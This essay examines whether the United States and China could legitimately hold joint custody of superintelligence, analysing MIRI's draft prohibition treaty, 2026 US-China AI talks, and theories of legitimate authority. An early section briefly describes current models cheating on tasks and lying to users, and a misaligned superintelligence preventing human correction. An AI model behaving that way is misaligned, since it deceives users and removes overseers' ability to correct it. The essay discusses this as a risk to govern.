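# Whether the United States and China could legitimately act as joint stewards of superintelligence

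## What joint custody by the United States and China would involve

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability at essentially all cognitive tasks. No laboratory has announced one, but several leading AI companies say they aim to build it, and most work on today's most capable models happens in the United States and China. Under joint custody, these two countries would together hold final authority over how superintelligence is built and used. Their governments would decide whether, when and how anyone may build it, and the decision would bind every other state as well as themselves.

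"Custody" could mean that the two countries would own superintelligence or that they would be its stewards. A steward controls something on behalf of others and must account to them for it, while an owner answers to nobody. Joint custody would be legitimate if the two powers had a right to make rules that others have reason to obey. Anyone who defends it as legitimate has to show that they would be stewards, and how hard that is depends on what they would control.

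In 2026 the US government adopted "Super Intelligence", or SI, as its name for all AI. This causes confusion in news reports, because an American official who mentions SI may mean an ordinary chatbot.

### Why the technology seems to need a custodian

The case for expecting superintelligence soon rests on rapid recent progress and a possible feedback loop. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that in about five years AI systems went from being unable to hold a conversation to solving hard exam questions and writing a substantial share of some technology companies' code. If AI systems take over AI research itself, each generation could help build the next, and progress from human level to far beyond it might take months or a few years. In 2025, some independent forecasters gave median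 dates between 2028 and 2033 for AI taking over this research.

The danger comes from how developers make these systems. An automated training process shapes a model's behaviour by adjusting hundreds of billions or trillions of numerical weights, and no one can tell from the weights why a model made a particular choice or how it would act in conditions unlike its training. Developers already struggle to stop current models from cheating on tasks and lying to users. A far more capable system with the wrong goals could prevent people from correcting it, and might then cause human extinction, either deliberately, to stop people from making competing AIs, or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

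Experts disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, supposing that AI comes to outperform humans at every task. These figures are only opinions, but the argument for custody does not require a high probability, only that the danger would reach people who had no part in creating it. It plainly would, since a failure in one laboratory would threaten people in Lagos as much as people in California. Success would not reassure them much either, because whoever controlled an obedient superintelligence might gain economic and military power that no other state could match. Every state therefore has an interest in what the others build, and all versions of joint custody start from that premise.

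### Three forms of joint custody

Under a shared prohibition, the two powers would agree that nobody, including themselves, may build superintelligence, and would stop anyone who tried. Other states would lose the freedom to build it, which few of them can use today. More significantly, they would hand over the judgement about danger to Washington and Beijing, which would decide how close to superintelligence is too close, which research and hardware to prohibit, and when the ban ends.

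A single shared project would pool the two countries' laboratories and chips in one programme and keep rivals out of the field. It is attractive because it would remove the race. Scher and colleagues count a joint global project among the main plans on offer, and cite Miles Brundage's idea of a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. Running such a project would give the two governments much more control than a ban would. They would decide when to go ahead, and therefore how much risk everyone on Earth runs, as well as what goals the system serves and on what terms other people share in the benefits. Scher and colleagues object on different grounds to going ahead under any management. They argue that nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, meaning give it goals compatible with human ones, and that an international body would know no better than a company.

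Two national projects under common rules would change the least. Each country would keep its own laboratories and go on competing, within agreed limits on, say, testing before release or the size of training runs. Such rules would amount to custody only if they also bound other countries. If France or India remained free to build what it liked, the rules would be an arms-control agreement between two competitors. If the rules instead barred other countries from competing, the two powers would be deciding for them how fast development goes and how much caution is possible, while keeping the gains for themselves, which makes this the hardest of the possible arrangements to describe as stewardship.

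### The MIRI draft agreement

The most concrete proposal is a prohibition, set out in a complete model treaty that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. The treaty has fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. MIRI is a research organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe.

Under Article I of the draft, every party promises not to develop or deploy superintelligence and to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so. The United States and China would stop their own frontier training along with everyone else's, rather than share superintelligence between them. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the plan's drawbacks. The ban would last, potentially for decades, until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They leave the exact test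 open, but their suggestions include a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems, an established consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to build superintelligence. The prohibition could therefore end in something like a shared project, though countries besides the United States and China would also monitor it.

An Executive Council, which under Article III "initially consists of" the United States and China, holds authority. It sets policy and the budget, approves inspections of suspected sites, and appoints the Director-General of a Coalition Technical Body, whose staff track chips and monitor training. All of the Council's proactive decisions need consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the Director-General may tighten or loosen the key thresholds immediately, but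 the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Because lifting the restrictions requires both countries to agree, either one can keep them in place, which suits a ban.

Article IV of the draft limits training by compute, the amount of calculation that goes into a model. Runs below 10^22 operations need no permission, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval. Anything above 10^24 is illegal, which is a strict limit, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had already taken about 3 × 10^24. A Brazilian university, for example, might want to train a model with 10^23 operations, which would take sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 of hardware in 2025) some ten weeks. Brazil would first have to report the run to the technical body, with all the code and data. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector would then have to attend in person and approve it in writing,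 and either could refuse or demand changes. Runs in California and Shenzhen would need the same two approvals, so the United States and China could veto each other's runs as well as Brazil's, but Brazil could not veto theirs.

Other articles extend the Council's authority. States must move every cluster larger than sixteen H100s into declared and monitored facilities within 120 days. MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of that size to what a well-funded university laboratory owns. The Council may cap the world's yearly production of AI chips, and the monitoring methods may include a way for the Council to switch chips off remotely if inspectors cannot verify their use. The technical body must pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments, and no other government has a right to receive it. In return, the parties may keep running existing AI models, buy chips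 from one another with a presumption of approval, and ask for exemptions for work such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

Under Article XI, a party with a grievance notifies the state it suspects, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to clarify. If that fails, the party may turn to the Executive Council, which can order more monitoring, require a state to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force. MIRI describes the Council as a possible "neutral arbitrator". It might well be neutral in a dispute between Brazil and India, but not in one between Brazil and China, because China would be judging its own conduct. Article X also requires consensus for a challenge inspection (a short-notice search of a suspected site), so either Council member can block a search of its own territory, and no other state can. The two powers would still watch each other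 through their intelligence services, as the draft encourages them to, but a third state without such services would have to rely on what the two chose to tell it.

States that stay outside the agreement fare worse. Under Articles I and VI they may not, with some exceptions, buy AI chips or the machines that make them, though they could still rent monitored computing in a member country. They may also face "Protective Actions" under Article XII, which lets any party, not only a Council member, act on credible evidence that a state or other actor is working towards superintelligence, whether or not that state has signed. The permitted measures extend to sabotage by cyberattack, seizing chips and military strikes on hardware. Force must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and outside emergencies sanctions and similar steps must come first. The acting state must explain itself in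 public, may not annex territory or seek regime change, and must stop once the threat has gone. Scher and colleagues derive this power from the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which they read as covering pre-emptive action when the threat is this large and this fast. Other parties promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews each action only afterwards. If its consensus rule applies to these reviews, as it seems to, a ruling against an American strike would need an American vote.

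How often this power might be used depends on the definition of superintelligence. Article II sets a very high bar, describing it as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", but also presumes that any unauthorised development beyond the training limits is aimed at superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 operations by mid-2025. A non-member that trained another model of that size, for any purpose, would be presumed to be pursuing superintelligence. They argue that compute has to serve as a proxy because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and that a threshold set too high could be fatal. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but it leaves non-members to bear the consequences when the proxy is wrong.

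Third states have little say over later changes to the text. Under Article XIV, the Council circulates proposed amendments to all parties with an explanation, and the amendments take effect once the Council's own members agree. Other parties may recommend changes, which the Council need not adopt, and may attend a review conference every three years. A state that dislikes the result can leave, but Article XV, as MIRI summarises it, requires twelve months' notice. During that period, the Council and the technical body may act to ensure that the departing state keeps no capacity to pursue superintelligence, and the state must cooperate. After leaving, it faces the limits on chip supply that apply to non-parties. It is hard to see how this procedure would work on the United States or China, since each would sit on the Council that was supposed to enforce it.

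Scher and colleagues give Taiwan special treatment because it makes most of the world's AI chips and Beijing would be unlikely to accept it as a fellow party. Their model is Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it declares itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. It could accept chip inspections the same way. This would let Taiwan take part without being a party, but its most valuable industry would come under production limits set by a council on which Beijing holds a veto. Taiwan would also need some exemption from the rule against selling chipmaking machines to non-parties.

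### Why only two members at the start

Scher and colleagues expect the Council to grow, most likely by adding states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development". Until then, the Council may invite selected parties to its debates and show them sensitive information. But Article III sets no criteria for membership, and since a change in the governance structure counts as an amendment, both the United States and China must consent to any new member. The commentary leaves new membership to bargaining among the interested states. MIRI acknowledges more openly that the Council may never grow, describing it as "initially and perhaps ultimately" made up of the two countries.

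Their reasons for starting this way are practical. No agreement can work without the United States and China, which host most frontier development. If the United States paused alone, they estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without restricting anyone else, the next developer would take perhaps a couple of years to catch up. The pact must therefore include both powers and apply worldwide. They think a coalition led by these two could draw in nearly all other states by offering some security and access to AI infrastructure and imposing sanctions on others. The rules can also keep up with the technology faster if fewer states must agree to each change.

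Most of this shows that an agreement without Washington and Beijing would fail, which few people would dispute, but not that a council of five or nine would fail. Only the point about speed counts against a larger council. It has some force, because under a consensus rule each of nine members would have a veto. But the draft already allows for fast action through the Director-General's thirty-day powers, which need nobody's prior consent and would work as well under a larger council. Scher and colleagues say that decision-making power in the draft "reflects the underlying geopolitical realities". That is probably right as a forecast of what the two powers would insist on, but showing that they are entitled to insist on it would need a separate argument.

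### What the two governments have agreed so far

No agreement in force comes close to the MIRI draft. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed during Trump's visit to China in May 2026 that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, and they settled its form at a summit in Washington in late September. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", whose purpose is "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", as quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). It promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

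China's State Council issued nearly the same sentences, with "AI" in place of "super intelligence". Its version, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints beside the American one, refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel "for AI incidents". *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, also uses only "AI". The White House said both sides had agreed to adopt the name "super intelligence", but Beijing did not use it in its own announcement. The difference matters when looking for signs of joint custody, because an American headline about a "super intelligence" pact refers to a pact about AI in general.

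Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using the channel, or what notice each side would give the other. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the public still did not know in mid-November who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. MIRI's sketch of a gradual path to a treaty includes secure channels between officials at the second of several stages. At that stage, the two governments would also disclose the capabilities of their most consequential AI systems and warn each other of major training runs, neither of which was promised in the September announcements.

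*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a speech on 10 November that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day, Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The report mentions no separate session of the Dialogue, so the leaders' own conversation may have been the exchange Bessent had described. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum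 Guardrails" for AI* (2026) adds that they settled on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and talked about superintelligence without defining it, but it is the only source for this and deserves little weight. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), and Washington had tightened its chip restrictions that same week.

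Neither government has claimed joint custody, and the American government has argued against anything resembling it. After the September summit, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control" (quoted in Stan). According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI when the two leaders were in Shenzhen, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. Under the MIRI draft, a Chinese inspector could halt a training run in California, which is presumably the kind of control Kratsios meant.

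Both governments speak as though their position carries duties. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the "two leading AI powers" need to work together to improve AI governance for the common welfare of the international community. In his November speech, Bessent spoke of reconciling competition with "the responsibilities of leadership". Neither man said who gave the two countries these responsibilities or to whom they would answer.

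## What makes a claim to special responsibility legitimate

Governments that take on a special duty usually want powers to go with it, although Bessent's phrase "the responsibilities of leadership" makes leadership sound like a burden. A state that undertakes to stop anyone from building superintelligence will need to inspect other people's laboratories. Other states might accept these inspections because it is right to, because it suits them or because they cannot prevent them. Philosophers and scholars of international relations have long tried to distinguish these reasons, but they have mostly considered national governments, trade bodies and nuclear powers.

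### The right to rule and the belief in it

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) defines normative legitimacy as the right to rule, where ruling means making rules and attaching penalties or rewards to get others to follow them. Under this definition, rulers must be morally justified in making and enforcing the rules. The people subject to the rules must also have a reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, that doesn't depend on approving of each rule. For example, someone who agrees to a club's rules when joining has a reason to follow even a rule that seems silly.

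Suppose the Executive Council in the MIRI draft refused to approve a Brazilian training run. If the Council had normative legitimacy, Brazil would have a reason to accept the refusal even if it thought the decision was a mistake. Without that legitimacy, Brazil would have reason to comply only if the refusal happened to be correct or the consequences of resisting were too severe.

Acceptance is a matter of what people believe. The German sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" in this sense, to mean that the participants in a regime have a certain faith in it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy*. Acceptance and the right to rule can each exist without the other. King Leopold II of Belgium had no right to rule the Congo, but his rule was accepted, at least among those whose opinion counted in diplomacy. The United States and the main European powers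 recognised his Congo state in 1884 and 1885, after he had promised to suppress the slave trade and keep the territory open to commerce. For years most governments treated his rule as rightful, while his agents took hostages and killed people to make the Congolese collect rubber. American federal courts had the right to order Southern states to desegregate their schools after 1954, though many white Southerners, including several governors, denied it.

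A vote of approval at the United Nations would therefore be good evidence that other governments accepted joint custody, but much weaker evidence that they should accept it. The Congo case also gives us reason to ask whose acceptance is being counted. Acceptance still matters in practice because, as Buchanan and Keohane point out, an international institution can do little if the states it addresses do not regard its rules as binding.

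They also separate legitimacy from self-interest and from justice. A country might join the MIRI agreement because members can buy chips, but that would show only that joining was in its interest. A somewhat unfair institution can still have the right to rule. People disagree too much about justice for any institution to satisfy everyone, and if people refused to support imperfect institutions, they would have no way to make those institutions fairer. Joint custody would therefore not be illegitimate merely because it was unequal.

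### Stewards, owners, hegemons and trustees

A hegemon is a state strong enough to set rules that others mostly follow. It may use this power well, and others may welcome it, but it can change the rules when they no longer suit it and, like an owner, does not have to justify its decisions to anyone.

Trusteeship is easy to confuse with stewardship because a trustee also acts for others. But in international affairs, trusteeship has rested on the idea that those others cannot yet look after themselves. After the First World War, Britain, France and several other states governed former German and Ottoman territories under mandates from the League of Nations, whose Covenant described the inhabitants as "not yet able to stand by themselves". The governing states reported every year to the League, and so to other governments rather than to the inhabitants.

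Stewardship, unlike trusteeship, does not assume that the people it serves are incapable of judging for themselves. Sensible residents of a block of flats can still leave the boiler to a manager, whom they can question and dismiss. Germany and India can judge the dangers of AI, and a defence of joint custody that assumed otherwise would be a defence of trusteeship.

Whether an arrangement counts as stewardship depends mostly on its accountability. Buchanan and Keohane divide accountability into three elements: standards that the power-holder must meet, information for those who judge its performance, and their ability to penalize it when it falls short. They add that many institutions have all three but are accountable to the wrong people. The World Bank, for instance, has traditionally answered to its biggest donors, which does little for the people affected by its decisions. By this measure,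 the MIRI draft makes the two powers fairly accountable to each other but hardly at all to third states, which would lack the information and have little power to penalize them.

### Great powers as holders of a role

The international relations scholar Hedley Bull gave the best-known account of why strong states might have special duties. In *The Great Powers and International Order*, a chapter of his book *The Anarchical Society*, Bull (1977) argues that besides military strength, a great power needs other states to recognise it as having "certain special rights and duties", and its own leaders and people to see it in the same way. The definition appears in Loke's *Unpacking the politics of great power responsibility*, a study of how states claim and contest such duties.

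Bull thought that states form a society, in that they share some interests and values and regard certain rules as binding on all of them. He saw being a great power as a role in that society, so it depends partly on other states. Kenneth Waltz was a leading realist, a school that explains world politics mainly by power and self-interest. He also wrote that the most capable states take on special responsibilities, but he thought they do so to preserve a system that favours them. On Bull's view, a small state has grounds for complaint when a great power neglects these responsibilities, whereas on Waltz's view it has none, since nobody owed it anything.

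Bull argues that great powers contribute to order by managing their relations with one another and by using their combined weight to direct everyone else's affairs. *Contemporary Great Power Relations* gives a longer list that covers both privileges and duties. The privileges include spheres of influence, favoured positions in international organisations and setting the diplomatic agenda. In return, great powers should avoid war among themselves, settle other states' crises before they spread, and lead on problems that threaten international society as a whole. Supporters of joint custody see superintelligence as a problem of this last kind.

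Bull claimed only that great powers can play this part and sometimes do. In a 1980 essay, "The Great Irresponsibles?", he asked whether the United States and the Soviet Union deserved their standing, and by then he thought they did not. Their behaviour had weakened their claim to the role, though neither country had become less powerful. On his account, a great power can therefore lose its special standing without losing any of its missiles or data centres.

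An article on E-IR, a website for students of international relations, objects that the "responsibility" of great powers seems to be only a flattering name for their use of power. When they manage one another, they are doing what realists call balancing power, and when they manage smaller states, they are using their superior strength. This is a fair description of many actual cases. But a claim of responsibility has content if other states can hold a great power to it by protesting, withholding cooperation or refusing to renew its privileges. A good test of such a claim is therefore to ask what the claimant would lose by failing to meet it.

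### How equal states come to have unequal duties

Bull left it rather unclear how such duties arise. In *Special Responsibilities* (2012), Mlada Bukovansky and colleagues start from the tension between states' legal equality and their great inequality in wealth, weapons and technology. Legal equality means that no state may simply command the rest, but a system of identical duties cannot solve a problem that needs the strong to do more. States get round this by giving some of their number extra duties, along with a degree of social approval for the power needed to carry them out.

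Allocating special responsibility is a political act, and capability alone does not confer it. Bukovansky and colleagues studied nuclear proliferation, the standard case, along with climate change and global finance. In all three, states allocated special responsibilities but kept arguing about who should have them and what they required. American power also differed across the three fields, which suggests that standing in one does not automatically carry over to another. The United States and China both have permanent seats on the United Nations Security Council, but that would not by itself give them special responsibility for superintelligence.

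According to the book that Loke quotes, special responsibilities depend on a "peer constituency", a group of equals from whom the duties partly derive and to whom the holders partly owe them. Under joint custody, each power's only peer would be the other, so they might satisfy each other completely and leave everyone else out. Loke also quotes the book's claim that handing out responsibilities changes who holds legitimate power. A country that agrees that Washington and Beijing are responsible for superintelligence will therefore find it harder to object later when they act on that responsibility.

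Buchanan and Keohane warn against a related shortcut they call "duty dumping", which is assuming that an institution has a duty just because it has the resources and nobody else is doing the job. This skips the question of how to share the burden fairly. A duty to prevent a harm also does not always bring authority over other people. A factory that pollutes a river must clean it up, for example, but does not gain the right to govern the towns downstream. So even if the United States and China had a duty to prevent harm from superintelligence, they would still have to justify the authority over others that joint custody would give them.

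### Loke's four questions

Beverley Loke criticizes the older literature for treating great-power responsibility as settled when states constantly argue about it. Loke proposes asking four questions about any such claim: who is responsible, to whom, for what, and why. For each, Loke would also check whether the powerful state claimed the responsibility or others assigned it.

Loke tests this against the case of China during the Second World War. President Franklin Roosevelt wanted China to be one of "Four Policemen" who would keep the peace after the war, largely because this would serve American interests. Chiang Kai-shek's government welcomed the role. Winston Churchill denied that China was a world power equal to the other three, and the Soviet Union was no more enthusiastic. China got its place anyway because the United States, the strongest of the four, sponsored it.

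Under joint custody, the American and Chinese governments would hold special responsibility. So far the claim to it comes mostly from the two governments, in remarks like Guo's about the "two leading AI powers", and from MIRI, a research organisation. Each government would first need the other to accept it as a partner. The wartime case suggests that such acceptance may be enough to obtain the position, though Roosevelt's sponsorship did not persuade Churchill that China had a right to it.

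If the United States and China are to be stewards of superintelligence, they must owe their duties to everyone whom a failure could harm, including people in third states as well as those states' governments. These duties must still bind the two powers when they conflict with American and Chinese interests. Broad responsibility is easy to claim, as Chiang did in 1940 when he said that China's responsibility extended to "the fate of East Asia and the world", and as Guo did when he referred to the common welfare of the international community.

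The scope of the responsibility depends on the form of custody. A prohibition would mainly require the two powers to prevent the development of superintelligence, at home as well as abroad. A shared project would add duties about the risks and benefits of going ahead. If each power ran its own project, they would at least owe restraint in their race. The scope can also shrink in negotiation. At the Dumbarton Oaks conference of 1944, which planned the United Nations, the Chinese delegation brought proposals on racial equality, justice and international law that went further than the other powers wanted, then trimmed them to protect its standing. A state that cares a great deal about being a custodian may similarly trim its proposals on safety.

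Loke observes that great powers are usually said to have special responsibility because they can influence events more than others, but that this does not explain why they would use their influence responsibly. The possible grounds for joint custody by the United States and China are their capability, their record in managing risk and their claim to represent humanity. One could add that they are creating most of the danger. As with the polluting factory, that seems to give them a duty to prevent the danger, but not necessarily any authority over others.

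### State consent

Loke's questions help to describe a claim, but they do not settle whether it is a good one. The oldest test for that is consent, and the argument behind it is short:

1. No state has natural authority over another.
2. A state can give others authority over itself by agreeing to it, much as a person takes on a duty by making a promise.
3. An international body therefore has authority over the states that agreed to it, within the terms of the agreement, and over no others.
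4. So joint custody would bind a third state only if that state had consented.

International law comes close to this position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legitimate Political Authority in International Institutions*, states owe one another roughly what they have promised in treaties, what custom requires, and respect for a few absolute prohibitions such as those on genocide and slavery. Custom works as a kind of tacit consent, since a state that persistently objects to a new custom is not bound by it.

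The two powers would be tempted to announce joint custody and treat other governments' silence as tacit consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) includes a counterexample from the legal scholar Lea Brilmayer. When the chair of a board proposes a meeting time and nobody objects, the members have consented. If a window washer makes the same proposal, their silence is not consent, because a window washer has no standing to put proposals to the board. Silence would count for more if everyone understood it as consent and could object without much difficulty or risk.

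Even express consent may not make a claim legitimate, because a weak state may sign when staying out would be ruinous, as Buchanan and Keohane say of the World Trade Organization. David Hume compared people with no real alternative to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea. Defenders of consent answer that promises made under pressure can still bind, as when soldiers surrender to save their lives. That is true, but a surrender hardly gives the victor a right to govern. Because the MIRI draft would penalize non-members, a signature might show little more than that a government wanted to avoid the penalties.

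A single government could also withhold consent to a ban out of spite or greed, and become the place where someone builds the dangerous system. Buchanan and Keohane object that requiring every state's agreement gives tyrannies a veto. They add that an oppressive government can't confer legitimacy by consenting, because it has none itself.

The philosopher Thomas Christiano has tried to repair the test by keeping state consent as a necessary part of legitimacy but reforming how states give it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, international institutions are legitimate to the extent that representative states agree to them after fair negotiation and that they do not systematically undermine basic human interests and rights. Other states must respect a refusal based on reasonable disagreement, but may disregard an irrational one. This deals with a government that refuses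 out of spite, but somebody has to decide which refusals are reasonable. If Washington and Beijing decided, they could treat every objection to their authority as evidence that the objector was unreasonable.

### Raz's service conception

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks how anyone could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. He had proposed years earlier that authority is justified by the service it does to those who obey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out this "service conception" as three linked claims.

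Brazil already has reasons to avoid helping to cause a global catastrophe and to give its hospitals and universities good tools. An authority's orders to Brazil should rest on reasons like these, which apply to Brazil regardless of the authority (the dependence thesis). The authority is justified over Brazil if Brazil would probably follow its own reasons better by treating the authority's rulings on training runs as binding than by judging each run for itself (the normal justification thesis). A ruling then replaces Brazil's assessment of the matters it covers, rather than being weighed alongside it (the preemption thesis).

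This argument doesn't require other countries to vote for the arrangement or sign up to it, which makes it the most promising of the tests for joint custody. It also gives coordination a large role. Every government might see good reason for caution and still race because it expects the others to, in which case each would do better by following a common rule. But the authority this argument supports varies by subject and by country. The custodians might have authority over very large training runs, where they know more than others, but not over medical software. They might also have it over a country with no experts, but not over one with an excellent safety institute.

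The most common moderate criticism that Raz answers is that political authority needs a special bond between rulers and ruled. The philosopher Stephen Darwall makes a similar point with the example of a financial adviser. A client may do better by following all the adviser's instructions, but has no duty to obey them, and the adviser has no standing to demand obedience. One reply is that the client has no such duty because he is free not to care about money. States are not free to be indifferent to causing a catastrophe, so Darwall's objection is weaker for superintelligence than for investments.

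Helping people act better on their own reasons may not be enough to give an authority legitimacy. In an example that Christiano adapted, George takes a job running a Nazi weapons factory because he is so incompetent that production will suffer. He acts better on his own reasons by following Nazi orders, yet it would be perverse to say that the Nazis have authority over him. Nathan Adams would therefore also require an authority to be trustworthy and to recognise the responsibility that comes with its power. The legitimacy of the United States and China as joint stewards would then depend on the two governments' conduct as well as the quality of their rulings.

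Raz accepted that in some matters, such as choosing a present for a parent, it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide well. This limit is called the independence condition. It may also cover whether a people should live in a world with superintelligence, although it applies less to a choice that also endangers their neighbours. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* goes further and argues that the normal justification thesis fails to capture when a democratic authority is legitimate.

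Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, criticises the requirement that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. Under joint custody, this requirement could be very hard to meet in practice, because outsiders would need to know whether the custodians judge risk better than they do, and much of the evidence would be secret.

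### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

Buchanan and Keohane propose a standard of legitimacy between state consent and global democracy. They think global democracy is unavailable because there is no worldwide public and no political structure through which it could exercise control. Their standard has several parts, and they intend it only for present institutions.

An institution that claims special responsibility should have the ongoing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. They need not all agree, since opposition from a democracy waging an unjust war could hardly discredit the institution. States might renew their consent by periodically reaffirming the founding treaty. The consent standard would be awkward for joint custody by the United States and China, because it would count the consent of countries such as Japan, Brazil and Germany but not China's.

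Minimal moral acceptability requires that an institution not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, which are the rights to physical security, liberty and subsistence. Comparative benefit requires that it provide something people could not otherwise get. Its legitimacy comes into question if a feasible alternative would do much better and switching would not be too burdensome. Joint custody by the United States and China would therefore have to compare well with a council of five or nine states, as well as with an unrestricted race.

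Institutional integrity is a rough match between what an institution professes and what it does. One example of failure is the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell $64.2 billion of oil under sanctions to pay for food and other supplies. More than half the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's circle, and United Nations bodies did not follow their own accountability procedures. If the United States and China shared custody of superintelligence, the obvious failure would be for one of them to train a model in secret.

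These three conditions are not strictly necessary. An institution that meets more of them has a stronger claim, but one that misses some may still be legitimate if there is no workable alternative, going without it would be bad enough, and it is able and willing to correct itself. Defenders of joint custody would probably rely on this exception. They would have to show that every part of it applies, and fear of extinction is not evidence that the United States and China would correct themselves.

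The rest of the standard concerns accountability. Outsiders can rarely see whether an institution meets the other conditions, so it must justify its important decisions in public and give independent groups the information to check them. Those groups must also be able to dispute the terms of accountability, including who gets to hold the institution to account. Persistent secrecy creates a presumption of illegitimacy. Custodians of superintelligence would have a stronger reason for secrecy than most institutions, since some of what they knew might help others build it. Buchanan and Keohane allow exceptions to openness, but the custodians could also use this reason to hide a broken promise.

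Karlsson Schaffer (2010), in *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions*, objects that Buchanan and Keohane do not show why democratic consent is necessary, and that they treat political disagreement as a problem of knowledge. Well-informed people could still disagree about whether anyone should ever build superintelligence. Buchanan and Keohane partly answer this objection, because they expect disagreement about an institution's goals and want outsiders to be able to challenge those goals. The answer is only partial because the ability to challenge a decision gives outsiders much less say than a share in making it.

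A further doubt comes from their footnotes, where they reject a stricter idea of legitimacy, which includes the right to use force and exclude rivals, as too strong for global institutions, which generally do not wield coercive power. But joint custody would exclude rivals, and the MIRI draft would let states bomb data centres. An arrangement with powers so close to a government's might have to meet a standard closer to the one for governments.

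### What joint custody would have to show

| Test | Conditions for joint custody | Main point in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| State consent, as Christiano amends it | Representative states agree after fair negotiation, and any state bound without its agreement refused on unreasonable grounds | Who decides that a refusal is unreasonable |
| Service conception | Each state acts better on its own reasons by following the two powers than by judging for itself, and can know this | Which choices a state should make for itself, even if it makes them worse |
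| Buchanan and Keohane | Rights-respecting democracies keep consenting. The two powers respect basic rights, do better than feasible alternatives, keep their own rules and let outsiders check and contest their decisions | Whether this is enough for an arrangement that may use force |

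## Capability and compute as grounds for custody

When Guo called the United States and China the "two leading AI powers", few governments would have disputed the description. It takes an argument to turn a lead into a right to govern, and the simplest one goes like this:

1. Only the United States and China can build superintelligence or stop others from building it.
2. Those who alone can prevent a catastrophe have a duty to prevent it.
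3. A duty carries the authority needed to discharge it.
4. So the United States and China have authority over all other states where superintelligence is concerned.

The argument that capability and compute justify custody is attractive because it doesn't require votes, treaties or trust in either government's good character. It relies on two principles that sound like common sense and on claims about chips and models that are only partly right. The step from having a duty to having authority is even weaker.

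### How far ahead the two countries are

The United States is far ahead in AI hardware, and China is a distant second. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which traces chips through customs records, reports that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China (including the chips China makes itself), and about 18% in all other countries combined. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has a larger share by number of chips, about 18% of the world's total, but it relies on weaker ones, partly because of American export controls.

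China's share is also insecure. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as the American company Nvidia in 2026. It also estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of the country's compute.

No third state comes close to the United States or China on its own. Germany, Japan and France once led in high-performance computing, but by May 2025 they had only marginal shares of the large clusters that Epoch AI tracks. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives the whole of Europe only about 5% of the world's compute even in 2031.

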